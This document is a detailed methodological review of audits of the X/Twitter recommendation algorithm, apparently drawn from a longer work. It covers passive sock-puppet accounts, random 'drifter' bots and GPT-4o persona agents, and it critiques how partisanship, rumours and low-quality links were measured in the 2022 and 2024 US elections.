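The chronological feed is biased toward people who post often, even though no model predicts the user's interest there and X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* offers it, as the Following feed, to users who want posts that are "not personalized". A list of the 50 newest posts gives someone who posts forty times a day forty times the space of someone who posts once. If the most partisan people in a network also post the most, its chronological feed will be more partisan than the network. In the audit, the left-leaning accounts had chronological feeds significantly further left than the people they followed, and the right-leaning accounts had feeds further right. So when the algorithmic feed differs from the chronological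 one, the recommender may be adding a slant or undoing one created by frequent posters. The Washington team archived 1.3 million of the followed accounts' posts for the 2024 paper, so it could have compared both feeds with everything those accounts posted, as Bandy and Diakopoulos did, but the feed audit uses the chronological feed as its baseline.

H was not entirely empty either. One of the 18 signals in Twitter's table is watching a video for a certain number of seconds or percentage of its length. A script that loads 50 posts and pauses while it saves them may well let a few videos play, and the platform would log them as watched. The effect was probably small in November 2022, because all the accounts ran the same script and would have produced similar noise. It would matter, though, if left-leaning and right-leaning networks differed in how much video they posted. An auditor repeating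 the design today would have to account more carefully for viewing time, because dwell is now among the actions that X predicts.

Despite these problems, D is still meaningful as the difference between two particular feeds, each of which selects from the network in its own way. The paper's results are easier to interpret when D is read this way.

### Election posts, politicians and partisanship

Duskin and colleagues counted a post as election-related if it was in a collection of 446 million posts that matched keywords such as "ballot" or "republican". Two of the researchers labelled 200 posts by hand and agreed with the keyword labels 90 and 84 percent of the time. In left-leaning accounts, election-related posts made up 24.9 percent of the algorithmic feed and 30.5 percent of the chronological feed. The team found no difference between the feeds in neutral and right-leaning accounts.

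By contrast, posts by candidates and elected officials were more common in the algorithmic feeds, at 5.4 percent, than in the chronological ones, at 2.9 percent. The regression tables in the preprint of the same title (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) imply that the algorithmic feed raised the odds that a post came from a politician by about a third for left-leaning accounts and by 90 percent for neutral accounts, and more than tripled them for right-leaning accounts. The left-leaning accounts therefore saw more from politicians but less about the election, which is possible because news outlets and ordinary users write most election posts. These results do not show that the recommender favoured politicians as such, because politicians tend to have large followings and posts that collect many likes, and a model that ranks by predicted engagement would promote their posts for that reason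 alone.

For partisanship, the team averaged the scores of the authors in each session, again from −1 to 1. The paper's main comparison is between two regression coefficients: moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted the average score 0.12 to the right, while having a right-leaning instead of a left-leaning network shifted it 1.54. A shift of 0.12 is equivalent to replacing six left-leaning authors in every hundred with right-leaning ones, and a shift of 1.54 is equivalent to replacing 77.

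The shift of 0.12 applies only to left-leaning accounts, because they are the reference group in the regression. Adding the interaction terms from the preprint gives a shift of about 0.11 for neutral accounts and 0.075 for right-leaning ones. The estimated averages are as follows.

| Network | Average of followed accounts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | −0.65 | −0.76 | −0.64 |
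| Neutral | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Right-leaning | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The rightward shift brought the feeds of left-leaning accounts closer to their network's average and moved the feeds of right-leaning accounts further from theirs. For left-leaning accounts, the chronological feed was to the left of the network, and the algorithmic feed brought the average back almost exactly to the network's. Duskin and colleagues call this a correction, and suggest that it may have happened because the algorithmic feed had fewer election posts and perhaps more apolitical ones, whose authors score near zero. That explanation can't work for right-leaning accounts, whose chronological feed was already to the right of the network, because more apolitical authors would have pulled their average to the left.

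The result for neutral accounts is less clear than the paper suggests. Duskin and colleagues write that recommended content pushed these accounts away from a balanced middle, but by the estimates above, the algorithmic feed is slightly closer to zero than the chronological one, on the opposite side. The shift in links is somewhat clearer. On a scale of site bias from −10 to 10, the average linked site went from −0.44 to 2.16. However, both averages fall in the category for the least biased sources, and the paper had to estimate the scores of 60 percent of the rated sites from their categories.

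The paper compares 0.12 with 1.54 and concludes that user preference, more than the algorithm, drives what people see. It treats this as evidence against the filter bubble, the idea that recommenders lead users into ever more one-sided content. The comparison deserves less weight, because a chronological feed contains only posts from the follow network, and two opposite networks are bound to produce opposite chronological feeds. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts in the algorithmic feed is more informative. It was 1.49, almost as wide as in the chronological feed. If out-of-network posts filled about half of these feeds, as they did in the audits of 2020 and 2024, the strangers whose posts the recommender added must have been roughly as partisan as the people the accounts already followed. In that case, the recommender was not pushing users to extremes, but it was actively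 reproducing the slant of their networks.

The audit accounts also had no preferences, and nearly everyone they followed was chosen at random or by Twitter. For Republican seeds, a network with 79 percent right-leaning follows has an average score of at least 0.58, even if all the other follows lean left, and one with 20 percent has an average of at most 0.20. Following Twitter's suggestions instead of friends' retweets therefore moved the network score by at least 0.38, more than three times the largest feed effect and in the opposite direction. In the regression, this appears as an effect of the network, although an algorithm produced it.

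### Election rumours

The team identified rumours by matching posts to a dataset of 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories about the election, such as the claim that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen invalidates it. They then counted the sessions in which an account encountered at least one matching post.

For right-leaning accounts, the share doubled from 14.17 percent of sessions in the chronological feed (34 of 240) to 28.33 percent in the algorithmic feed (68 of 240), based on five accounts with 48 sessions each. The count rose from 10 to 23 of 384 sessions for neutral accounts and fell from six to one of 240 for left-leaning accounts. Only the change for right-leaning accounts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though the paper's introduction also mentions neutral accounts.

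Counting sessions with at least one rumour makes rumours look more common than they are. If the rumour posts were scattered independently, these percentages would correspond to about 3 posts in 1,000 in the chronological feeds of right-leaning accounts and about 6 in 1,000 in their algorithmic feeds. The labels also cover any post about a rumour, so they may include posts correcting one. The 240 sessions are not independent either, since a single popular post about stolen ballots could reach all five right-leaning accounts on the same evening. As described in the paper, the model lets accounts differ in how many rumours they see overall, but it doesn't obviously let them differ in how strongly they respond to the change of feed. Even if all five had moved in the same direction, that would happen by chance one time in 16.

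The doubling is a reasonably good sign of the direction for networks like these, but not of the exact size of the effect.

### Low-quality links and the choice of denominator

The second measure of reliability was whether a post linked to a site on the Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources, a list of sites that often fail fact-checks. This measure leads to opposite conclusions depending on the denominator. The table shows the counts and both percentages, which are averaged across accounts and so differ slightly from percentages calculated from the counts.

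| Network and feed | External links | Low-quality links | As % of posts | As % of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, chronological | 2,412 | 89 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Left-leaning, algorithmic | 157 | 14 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| Neutral, chronological | 4,708 | 496 | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Neutral, algorithmic | 1,237 | 250 | 1.3 | 20.0 |
| Right-leaning, chronological | 2,394 | 708 | 5.8 | 31.5 |
| Right-leaning, algorithmic | 270 | 84 | 0.7 | 29.3 |

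The left-leaning accounts saw 89 low-quality links among 12,491 posts in the chronological feed and 14 among 13,120 posts in the algorithmic feed, a decrease of 84 percent. But low-quality links rose from 3.8 to 9.0 percent of all links. Whether the recommender appears to have reduced or worsened the problem therefore depends on whether one looks at the number of low-quality links or their share.

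Both are right about their own quantity, because the two are connected by a third:

low-quality links per post = links per post × low-quality share of links

For the left-leaning accounts, the share of tweets with links fell from 19.3 percent to 1.2 percent in the algorithmic feed, while the share of those links that were low-quality grew to about 2.4 times its size. Together, these changes reduced the share of tweets with low-quality links to 15 percent of its former value. This drop happened almost entirely because the algorithmic feed had so few links of any kind, a stronger version of the pattern Bandy and Diakopoulos had found in 2020.

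If the recommender had removed links without regard to quality, about six of the 157 that remained (3.7 percent) would have been low-quality, but 14 were. Low-quality links fell by 84 percent and all other links by 94 percent. The recommender therefore removed links to unreliable sites less thoroughly than other links, but it did not promote those sites to these accounts. The excess amounts to about eight posts in 24 days across five accounts. The difference is statistically significant in the paper's model, but with only 14 links, one or two prolific authors could account for much of it.

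The results for right-leaning accounts show that such a percentage can rise or fall depending on how it is calculated. Averaged across accounts, which gives every account the same weight, the low-quality share of links fell slightly, from 31.5 to 29.3 percent. Pooling all the links, which gives every link the same weight, produces a slight rise, from 29.6 percent (708 of 2,394) to 31.1 percent (84 of 270). The regression shows no difference between the feeds for this group, which seems the right conclusion.

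The right denominator depends on the question. Exposure is best measured per post or per session, since a user reads posts, while links are the right base for testing whether the ranking treats unreliable sites differently from reliable ones. Duskin and colleagues worry about studies that report only the volume of low-quality links, because a platform can improve that figure by suppressing all links, including those to reporting that might correct a false story.

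The volume of low-quality links also does not capture falsehoods posted without a link. In right-leaning accounts, the number of sessions with at least one low-quality link fell from 222 out of 240 to 65 over three and a half weeks, while the number with an election rumour doubled. An auditor who checked only the web addresses would have reported a large improvement.

A passive account also can't measure how many posts people would read in each feed. The script stopped after about 50 posts in each, but people tend to stay longer in an algorithmic feed. Duskin and colleagues cite an experiment on real Twitter users in which the algorithmic feed had a lower rate of abusive posts than the chronological one, but its users still saw more abusive posts in total.

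## The audit of X during the 2024 US presidential election

Ye and colleagues focused their audit of X on out-of-network posts. They ran 120 passive accounts from 2 October to 19 November 2024, ending two weeks after the presidential election, and collected 9.79 million posts from the For You feed. Out-of-network posts have no chronological baseline, so the researchers instead used a group of accounts that followed both sides of American politics as the baseline.

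### Balanced accounts as a baseline

The accounts formed four groups of 30. Each left-leaning account followed 14 others: ten news outlets, the Democratic candidates Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, and the official accounts of the House and Senate Democrats. Each right-leaning account followed ten outlets and the equivalent Republican accounts. For each side, the researchers randomly drew seven outlets from the moderate category and three from the more partisan one on a chart by AllSides, a company that rates American news sources from left to right. The balanced accounts followed centre-left and centre-right outlets and both presidential candidates. The neutral accounts followed nobody. Four times a day, a script saved about 500 posts from each neutral account's feed and about 700 from each of the others.

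Left-leaning and balanced accounts both signal an interest in American politics, but only the left-leaning ones take a side. If a commentator appears more often in left-leaning feeds than in balanced ones, the recommender has presumably responded to that difference. Neutral accounts would be a worse baseline because comparing against them would mix the effect of taking a side with the effect of following politics at all.

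Comparing the partisan accounts with the balanced accounts cannot reveal a tilt that X applies to everyone. The comparison also assumes that the groups differ only in political direction, but they differ in intensity too, because each partisan account followed three strongly partisan outlets and two congressional party accounts, while the balanced accounts followed none of these. The balanced accounts are also balanced only in the number of sources they follow from each side. A newspaper with 50 million followers would count the same as a magazine with one million, although a recommender that searches the network around each may find far more material around the newspaper.

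The choice of baseline also affects whether a recommender appears to create an echo chamber. Suppose a left-leaning account follows only left-leaning users, and 80 percent of the posts it sees from strangers come from the left and 20 percent from the right. A balanced account sees half from each side. Compared with the balanced account, the recommender amplifies left-leaning strangers by 60 percent. Compared with the left-leaning account's own chronological feed, which is entirely left-leaning, it makes the feed more mixed. Ye and colleagues note that earlier studies found more centrist recommendations, and suggest that X may have moved away from promoting moderate content. That may be right, but the different baselines could also explain the disagreement even if the recommender had not changed.

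### Exposure weighted by rank

People see more of the top of a feed than of the bottom, so the researchers gave each post a weight. The exposure of a given user in one audit account's feed is

E = (1000 / N) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where N is the number of posts collected from the audit account, n is how many of them came from that user, and each p is the estimated chance that a real person would see the post. The chance falls with the post's rank r:

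p(r) = A·e^(−λr)

For a feed of 500 posts, A is 1.009 and λ is 0.0120. The first post has a weight of almost exactly 1, the 58th has 0.5, the 100th has 0.30 and the last has 0.0025. The weights sum to about 83 per 500 posts, or 167 per 1,000, so an exposure of 1 is about 0.6 percent of everything the account is estimated to see.

The value of λ gives the first fifth of the feed 70 percent of the weight. Ye and colleagues took this proportion from research on TikTok and YouTube, where the top fifth of an account's videos receives more than 70 percent of its views. That research describes how views are distributed across one creator's videos, so it is a weak guide to how far people scroll. In a feed of 700 posts, the formula puts roughly 40 percent of the weight on posts after the 100th, but Hays (2024), in *Elon Musk's tweets about politics appear in X users' feeds*, scrolled through only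 60 to 100 posts in five minutes.

### How unequal the recommendations were

To find out whether a few users dominated the recommendations, Ye and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for each audit account, over all the users recommended to it:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Eᵢ − Eⱼ| / (2n²Ē)

Here n is the number of recommended users, Ē is their average exposure, and the numerator is the sum of the differences in exposure between every two users, counting each pair in both directions. For four users with exposures of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the differences add up to 20 and the average is 2, so G = 20 / (2 × 4² × 2) ≈ 0.31.

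The inequality of recommendations averaged above 0.45 across the groups. Right-leaning accounts had the most unequal recommendations, followed by balanced, left-leaning and neutral accounts, and the difference between every pair of groups was significant at the 0.001 level. The right-leaning accounts' recommendations therefore came more heavily from a few popular users than the other groups' did.

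Ye and colleagues compare their figure with the 0.6 to 0.7 that Bartley and colleagues found among followed accounts, and conclude that inequality is similar inside and outside the network. The comparison is loose because a followed account that never appears can count as a zero, but nobody can list all the strangers who might have appeared and didn't. In the small example, adding four users with no exposure raises the coefficient from 0.31 to 0.66.

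Rank weighting also creates inequality. If a single session showed one post from each of 500 users, the weights alone would produce a coefficient of 0.67, even though every user appeared equally often. Ranks average out over many sessions, so the coefficient depends partly on how long an account ran. The neutral accounts ran for much less time than the others, which makes their low coefficient hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues attribute the low coefficient to a possible cold start, in which the recommender has too little data about an account to concentrate on a few users.

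### The amplification ratio

For each recommended user, Ye and colleagues averaged the exposure over the 30 accounts in a partisan group and compared it with the average over the balanced accounts:

a = ((E_partisan + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1) × 100%

The 1 in both terms avoids division by zero when balanced accounts never saw a user. It also stops rarely seen users from producing enormous percentages. But it makes the ratio depend on how visible the user was to begin with, even when the exposure doubles every time:

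| Exposure in partisan feeds | Exposure in balanced feeds | Actual increase | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% | 9% |

The result also depends on the unit. If the researchers had measured exposure per 10,000 posts instead of per 1,000, the values in the last row would have been 2 and 1, and the ratio 50 percent. Increases and decreases are also asymmetrical, since a rise from 1 to 2 is an amplification of 50 percent but a fall from 2 to 1 is a de-amplification of only 33 percent. The ratio works well for showing the direction of a difference and for ranking users who are about equally visible.

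### What the partisan accounts saw

Among the 50 users recommended most in each partisan group, X generally amplified like-minded users and de-amplified opponents. In left-leaning feeds, the former prosecutor Ron Filipkowski, the commentary account "Mueller, She Wrote" and the actor George Takei gained the most exposure relative to balanced feeds, while Elon Musk, Charlie Kirk and Jack Posobiec lost the most. In right-leaning feeds, the influencer catturd2, Juanita Broaddrick and the commentator DC_Draino gained the most. Because these changes are relative to balanced feeds, Musk could still have appeared often in left-leaning ones.

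Amplified users' exposure rose by an average of 36.76 percent in left-leaning feeds and 30.29 percent in right-leaning feeds, a statistically significant difference. These percentages understate the change because the ratio adds 1 to both exposure values. A reported increase of 36.76 percent corresponds to an actual increase of 49 percent for a user with a baseline exposure of 3, 74 percent for a baseline of 1, and 110 percent for a baseline of 0.5.

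The gap between left and right may largely come from the denominator, N, which counts every post in a feed. Strangers wrote 62.27 percent of the posts in balanced feeds, 59.23 percent in left-leaning feeds and 55.88 percent in right-leaning feeds. Compared with balanced feeds, their share was about 5 percent lower in left-leaning feeds and 10 percent lower in right-leaning ones. For a user with a baseline exposure of 2, correcting for this changes the two averages to about 42 percent on the left and 41 percent on the right. The correction is rough, but it makes the difference between the two sides doubtful.

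The evidence for like-minded amplification is much stronger. With 30 accounts per group, chance is unlikely to explain much of the pattern, although in 50 tests at the 5 percent level, two or three users would look significantly different by luck. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered the first few weeks and about 5 million posts, Ye and colleagues named two of the same three users as the most amplified on each side. Individual rankings were less stable, and only one of the three most de-amplified users in right-leaning feeds was the same in both versions.

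All 30 left-leaning accounts followed the same four political accounts and drew their outlets from the same short lists, so using more accounts did not add more kinds of user. Their results show how consistently X treated one type of follow network, but not how treatment varies among left-leaning people. Bandy and Diakopoulos used far fewer accounts, but each copied a different person's follows.

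Advertisers may also have paid for some of the amplification. The paper's combined list of 67 top out-of-network users includes the shoe brand Canles, with about 7,400 followers, and an Epoch Times reporter with fewer than 3,000. Users that small are unlikely to reach the top of anyone's recommendations without advertising. Promoted posts made up 7 to 8 percent of the partisan and balanced feeds. If advertisers target people by the politicians they follow, the promoted posts will look like algorithmic amplification of the same side.

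Ye and colleagues also observe that X now amplifies commentators and influencers, whereas earlier research had concentrated on news media and elected politicians. The study's design partly explains this for the partisan accounts. They already followed leading politicians and several outlets on their own side, so those could not appear among the recommendations from accounts they did not follow. But the pattern was clearest for the neutral accounts, which followed nobody. Ye and colleagues suggest that X's preference for paying subscribers may contribute, and the multipliers that Bekavac and Mayer found in the 2023 code make that plausible.

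### The accounts that followed no one

X switched off the feeds of neutral accounts, which followed nobody, after seven days, so Ye and colleagues had to keep opening new ones to have at least 30 running. During the election period, X began switching off the feeds of new neutral accounts immediately, which left about ten older ones after 5 November. The neutral group's data therefore comes from a series of short-lived accounts, and mostly from before the vote.

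Ye and colleagues labelled recommended users as left- or right-leaning if they had ties to a party or to a media outlet with a known slant. The table shows how exposure was divided among the users that neutral accounts saw most, with the remainder in the last column.

| Users included | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | No clear leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30.16% | 12.92% | 56.92% |
| Top 50 | 35.26% | 22.34% | 42.40% |
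| Top 100 | 31.39% | 20.83% | 47.78% |

Right-leaning users had 2.3 times as much exposure as left-leaning users in the top 20, 1.6 times as much in the top 50 and 1.5 times as much in the top 100. In a list of only 20, one or two very prominent people can change the result considerably. The paper gives no margin of error for these shares.

The labels apply to authors, so a post by a right-leaning user about a rocket launch counts as right-leaning exposure. Two journalistic tests from the same month looked at the posts themselves. The Wall Street Journal's *X algorithm feeds users political content whether they want it or not* reports that new accounts with only nonpolitical interests saw pro-Trump material about twice as often as pro-Harris material. The Washington Examiner's *X algorithm shows users political content whether they want it or not* gives the number of accounts as 14. Hays's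 test for *Fortune* collected about 4,500 posts from 12 new accounts over five days. Between 55 and 82 percent of the political posts were obviously pro-Trump or anti-Harris, and only 46 of all the posts collected were obviously pro-Harris. These samples are small, but their results lean in the same direction as the audit's.

### Bias, popularity or a cold start

Ye and colleagues call the result for the neutral accounts a default right-leaning bias. This is well supported as a description of what new accounts saw in those weeks. The figures don't establish the much stronger claim that X's recommender favours the right as such, for example through a rule that boosts certain accounts, because several other causes could produce them.

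The simplest explanation for a right-leaning skew in X's recommendations is popularity, since users in 2024 engaged more often with Republican content. In *On Elon Musk's X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear*, a *Washington Post* analysis, Harwell and Merrill examined about 150,000 posts by the 50 most active congressional accounts of each party. Since July 2023, the Republicans' posts had drawn 7.5 billion views and the Democrats' 3.3 billion, partly because the Republicans posted more. They found no evidence of direct manipulation. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, which studied Twitter before it was renamed X, attributes the advantage of right-leaning accounts mainly to agitating posts and attention from Musk, and not necessarily to their politics.

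Popularity can't fully show whether the recommender is biased, because posts get views partly from appearing in For You, so a bias would also raise view counts. The Wall Street Journal found that fewer than a third of the different posts its accounts saw were political, but that X repeated the political posts so often that they filled about half of the feed. The recommender produces this repetition, even if it is optimized only for engagement.

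The interests chosen at sign-up are a weaker explanation. X's *Our approach to recommendations* lists them among its signals, and random selection only averages their influence across the topics X offers. If those topics lean overall towards ones popular with conservatives, so will the average neutral account. But the newspaper tests suggest that interests affect the amount of political content more than its partisan lean. In the Journal's test, an account interested in crafts, theme parks and running saw the most political content, and one interested in science, music and travel saw the least. Hays's accounts had interests ranging from fashion to finance, and politics still made up between 19 and 83 percent of their feeds.

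The effect of location is harder to judge. Ye and colleagues used a VPN to reduce it, but a VPN still gives an account an apparent location, and the posts popular in a swing state in October may be very different from those popular in a safe state. The Journal registered its accounts in five states, four of them battlegrounds. A rightward tilt also seems to occur outside American elections. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a 2025 test in which Sky News ran nine new accounts posing as British users with left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral interests. Sky News concluded that X pushed right-wing views.

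At a cold start, an account that follows nobody gives X almost none of the follows, likes and network activity that X names as signals for For You. But X's account-suggestion service, which also supplies posts for the feed, can still use the account's language, location and days since sign-up, which X lists among the service's signals. The Wall Street Journal found that X often suggested Musk as the first account for a new user to follow. The service may have put Musk's posts in the neutral feeds in the same way, without a separate rule to boost them.

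Some evidence suggests deliberate boosting, but it mostly concerns Musk's own posts. The Journal had earlier reported that engineers raised the reach of his posts in 2023 after he complained. One of two former Twitter employees who spoke to Hays thought a "manual override" was almost certain. Graham and Andrejevic found that engagement with Musk's posts rose suddenly in mid-July 2024 and that conservative accounts did better than progressive ones from then on. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* notes that their unpublished working paper involves just ten accounts. Both changes also coincide with the assassination attempt on Donald Trump on 13 July, which would have drawn attention to conservative accounts under any algorithm.

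The audit's best clue to the cause of the right-leaning tilt comes from the balanced accounts, which followed a few sources from both sides. Ye and colleagues report that these accounts received a roughly even mix of left- and right-leaning recommendations. If X had lifted right-leaning users for everyone, the tilt should have appeared in these feeds too. It largely disappeared, which fits better with a default that applies mainly when the recommender has little data about an account's interests. However, "roughly even" is a judgment from a chart of the top 20 users and could miss a modest tilt. Morosini and colleagues, whose AI agents used X in the same month, did find that X amplified right-leaning content relative to the chronological feed for accounts that followed people and liked posts.

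Popularity and a cold start together seem the most likely explanation for most of the right-leaning skew in neutral feeds, with special treatment of Musk probably adding to it. An auditor could test this by comparing left- and right-leaning posts of the same age, with similar numbers of likes and from accounts with similar numbers of followers. If the right-leaning posts still appeared more often in neutral feeds, popularity could not fully explain the skew. If they did not, the result would be less conclusive, because the number of likes depends on earlier recommendations.

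Few real people use X as the neutral accounts did, because anyone who follows nobody loses the feed within a week. But these accounts do cover newcomers, a group that other research tends to miss. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, an expert points out that an experiment with real users in the summer of 2023 included only people who already used X often, so its results don't cover newcomers.

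### Why the accounts never reacted to a post

Ye and colleagues give a third reason for avoiding interaction, besides the risk of feedback loops and of unequal reactions from left and right. They wanted to know what the recommender does with a fixed set of follows, and reacting to posts would have interfered with that. Some audits of YouTube, by contrast, let bots follow recommendations to see whether they lead towards radical material. Ye and colleagues add in their ethics statement that passive accounts avoid disrupting other people's use of the platform.

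The researchers acknowledge that, because the accounts were passive, the audit misses any effect that likes, replies and clicks would have had on the recommendations. It is unclear which way this skews the results. A user who likes only posts from one side might see more posts from like-minded strangers than these accounts did, and a user who mostly likes football posts might see fewer. The follow lists may also skew the results, because following fourteen political accounts and nothing else sends an unusually clear signal that a real person's friends and hobbies would probably weaken.

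Their other stated limits are that the study took place during an election period, that the balanced baseline may not represent other kinds of users or other countries, and that interests, age and location still influenced the neutral accounts. They also conclude that a new user's recommendations "quickly become filled with like-minded voices" after a few partisan follows, which goes further than the published results. These are averages over the whole period, so they show that the recommendations became like-minded, but not whether this took an hour or three weeks. Each account's feed was saved four times a day, so comparing the first sessions with later ones would show how quickly the change happened.

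## Audit accounts that engage with content: random bots and AI agents

Ye and colleagues accepted that their passive accounts would miss any effect of likes, replies and clicks on the recommendations. Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, instead used 15 bots that posted, liked and followed at random on Twitter in 2019. Morosini and colleagues let an AI model decide what their accounts did on X in November 2024. In both active audits, the researchers fixed the rule that produced the accounts' actions but let the actions vary.

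### Why random behaviour counted as neutral

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how Twitter, including its users, affects someone without political preferences. Real people have preferences, and a passive account would miss much of the effect because other users mostly respond to active accounts. The team therefore built "drifters", bots that act on posts without understanding them.

Each time a drifter activated, it chose an action at random. The team estimated the probabilities from a sample of real users: 35 percent for a like, 25 for a follow, 15 for a new post, 10 each for a repost and an unfollow, and 5 for a reply. The drifter then chose a target at random. For a like, for example, it picked a post from its timeline 60 percent of the time, a post liked by an account it followed 30 percent of the time, and a trending post 10 percent of the time. Drifters performed 20 to 30 actions a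 day and were inactive from midnight to 7 a.m.

The drifters were designed to differ only in the first account they followed. Three started with each of five news outlets, which the team took to represent five positions from left to right: The Nation, The Washington Post, USA Today, The Wall Street Journal and Breitbart News. Each drifter then followed five of the accounts its outlet followed and five of the outlet's followers. The drifters ran from 10 July to 1 December 2019.

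A drifter acts without regard to politics, so if it ends up surrounded by Republicans, a political preference built into the bot can't be the reason. In this sense, the paper calls the behaviour "neutral, not necessarily realistic". But a rule that ignores politics can still push accounts in a particular direction. Half of a drifter's new follows came from the people its friends followed, and those followed by several friends were more likely to be chosen. This draws an account further into any close-knit group it starts near, so the rule will have more effect on one political side if that side is more tightly connected.

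### Where the drifters ended up

The table shows the drifters' networks in mid-November.

| First account followed | Followers, average | Followers, lowest to highest | Accounts followed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nation (left) | 98 | 53–124 | 209 |
| The Washington Post (centre-left) | 82 | 24–150 | 197 |
| USA Today (centre) | 37 | 34–38 | 150 |
| The Wall Street Journal (centre-right) | 143 | 87–177 | 254 |
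| Breitbart News (right) | 194 | 145–225 | 303 |

Chen and colleagues report that the partisan drifters gained followers faster than the centrist ones, and the right-wing drifters faster than the left-wing ones. These differences are highly significant in their main test, which counts each day's change as a separate observation, with nearly 400 per group. A more cautious test in the supplement uses one growth rate per drifter. Its p-values are 0.006 for right against centre, 0.054 for left against centre and 0.060 for right against left, all above the threshold of 0.005 after correcting for five groups. The difference between right and centre still looks real, because the least popular right-wing (Breitbart) drifter had almost four times as many followers as the most popular centrist (USA Today) one, but the other two differences are much less certain.

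The first column almost entirely determines the last. To avoid looking like spam, a drifter could follow someone new only while the number of accounts it followed was below its number of followers plus 113. By mid-November, all 15 drifters were within seven accounts of that limit. The Breitbart drifters followed twice as many accounts as the USA Today drifters because more people had followed them. This difference is a legitimate result in a study of Twitter's whole ecosystem, since it shows how other users' reactions shape an account's network, but it would complicate a study of the recommender, because the groups would differ in the size of their follow networks as well as in politics.

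The team looked for echo chambers by measuring density, the share of possible links among an account's friends and followers that actually exist. The Breitbart drifters had denser networks than the USA Today drifters (p = 0.001) and The Nation drifters (p = 0.019). Their friends and followers also formed more closed triangles than those of The Nation drifters, but the higher density accounts for that difference.

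Almost 15 percent of the links in the timelines of drifters that started by following Breitbart led to low-credibility sites, even though the team did not count Breitbart itself. This was significantly more than in any other group, including the drifters that started with the Wall Street Journal. But Breitbart was the only right-wing starting point in the experiment, and a drifter could never unfollow its first account. The figure therefore describes the part of the network around Breitbart, and the results might have been different for another conservative outlet.

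Over the five months, the drifters that started on the left moved towards the political centre, both in what they saw and in what they posted, while those that started on the right stayed there. But one drifter that began with The Washington Post ended up among conservatives, and one that began with The Wall Street Journal ended up among liberals after it happened to follow CNN. Each group had three drifters, so one such accident changes a third of the group's data.

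The finding about Twitter's own role is the weakest. Chen and colleagues compared the political slant of each drifter's timeline with the slant of posts by the accounts it followed, and found no strong or consistent difference. CNetS's *Probing political bias on Twitter with drifter bots*, a summary from the Indiana University research centre behind the project, concludes that the conservative bias "results from user interactions (and abuse) rather than platform algorithms". But the drifters read their timelines through Twitter's programming interface, which did not provide the ranked feed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not evaluate personalised ranking or Twitter's friend recommendations. The comparison shows only that this interface delivered posts from followed accounts without an obvious political filter.

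The experiment shows that other users can influence an account that has no preferences, drawing it towards one side and towards unreliable links, even when no ranking model selects what it reads.

Indiana University's ethics board approved the protocol. The team used only 15 drifters to reduce possible harm, named them after fictional robots, gave them robot pictures and barred them from sending direct messages. Even so, by mid-November each drifter had posted about 835 times and liked about 1,170 posts, regardless of whether the content was true. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such bots might share misinformation.

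### One behaviour, several profiles

Morosini and colleagues replaced random draws with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, playing one of 14 personas. They took the personas' demographics from US census data and their politics from a Pew Research Center typology. One persona is a Black woman in Tennessee, aged 18 to 29, with a bachelor's degree and the politics of Pew's "Outsider Left", a young, liberal group with little enthusiasm for the Democratic Party. For each post, the model received the persona's description and the post's text, author and numbers of likes, reposts and replies, then chose one of the four permitted actions.

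The personas serve a specific comparison. Let Y be some property of an account's feed, such as the share of toxic posts. Let s be a profile signal that X can see, such as a birth date, and π the behaviour policy, meaning the rule that turns posts into actions. The target is

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where E is the average over many accounts. The signal changes from s₀ to s₁, and the policy stays the same. A comparison of real older and younger users instead measures

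E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀]

in which both change. Suppose toxic posts make up 6 percent of the feeds of users over 65 and 4 percent of the feeds of users under 30. If accounts that behave like the younger group but state an older age see 5 percent, then one percentage point of the gap is X's response to the stated age and the other comes from how older people behave. Δ is only the first of these.

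The team planned to run 80 accounts for each persona. Twenty had the original profile, and three other groups of 20 each had one signal changed. For the woman in Tennessee, one group connected from Arizona, one stated an age of 65 or over, and one had a man's name. The prompt stayed the same for all 80, so the model always acted as the young woman.

Accounts with the same policy can still take different actions. If X shows the "older" accounts different posts, the model will like different posts, and X will respond to those likes. Δ includes this feedback loop. Each account also began by choosing whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions, which may depend on age or location, so Δ includes the effect of those suggestions too.

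Passive accounts can also estimate Δ, since "ignore everything" is a fixed policy too. Comparing two groups with identical follow lists but different birth dates would show how X responds to age when accounts have no engagement history. The AI model is needed only to test whether that response changes once accounts have one.

### What X showed the AI agents

Sign-up problems reduced the planned 1,120 accounts to 826, which ran for a median of 12 days between 5 and 28 November 2024. Each was supposed to complete four ten-minute sessions a day on For You and four on Following. The log contains 243,259 decisions, or about 25 per account per day across both feeds. The passive accounts of Duskin and colleagues saved about 100 posts a day from each feed. The difference is apparently due to the time it takes to consult an AI model about every post.

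The table gives the average share of each type of content in the two feeds and the resulting amplification. The For You shares can be calculated from the other figures in the paper. "High-reach" means the author had more followers than the median author in the sample.

| Content | Following | For You | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
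| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| High-reach | 64.5% | 66.7% | +3.4% | −11.0% | +38.4% |

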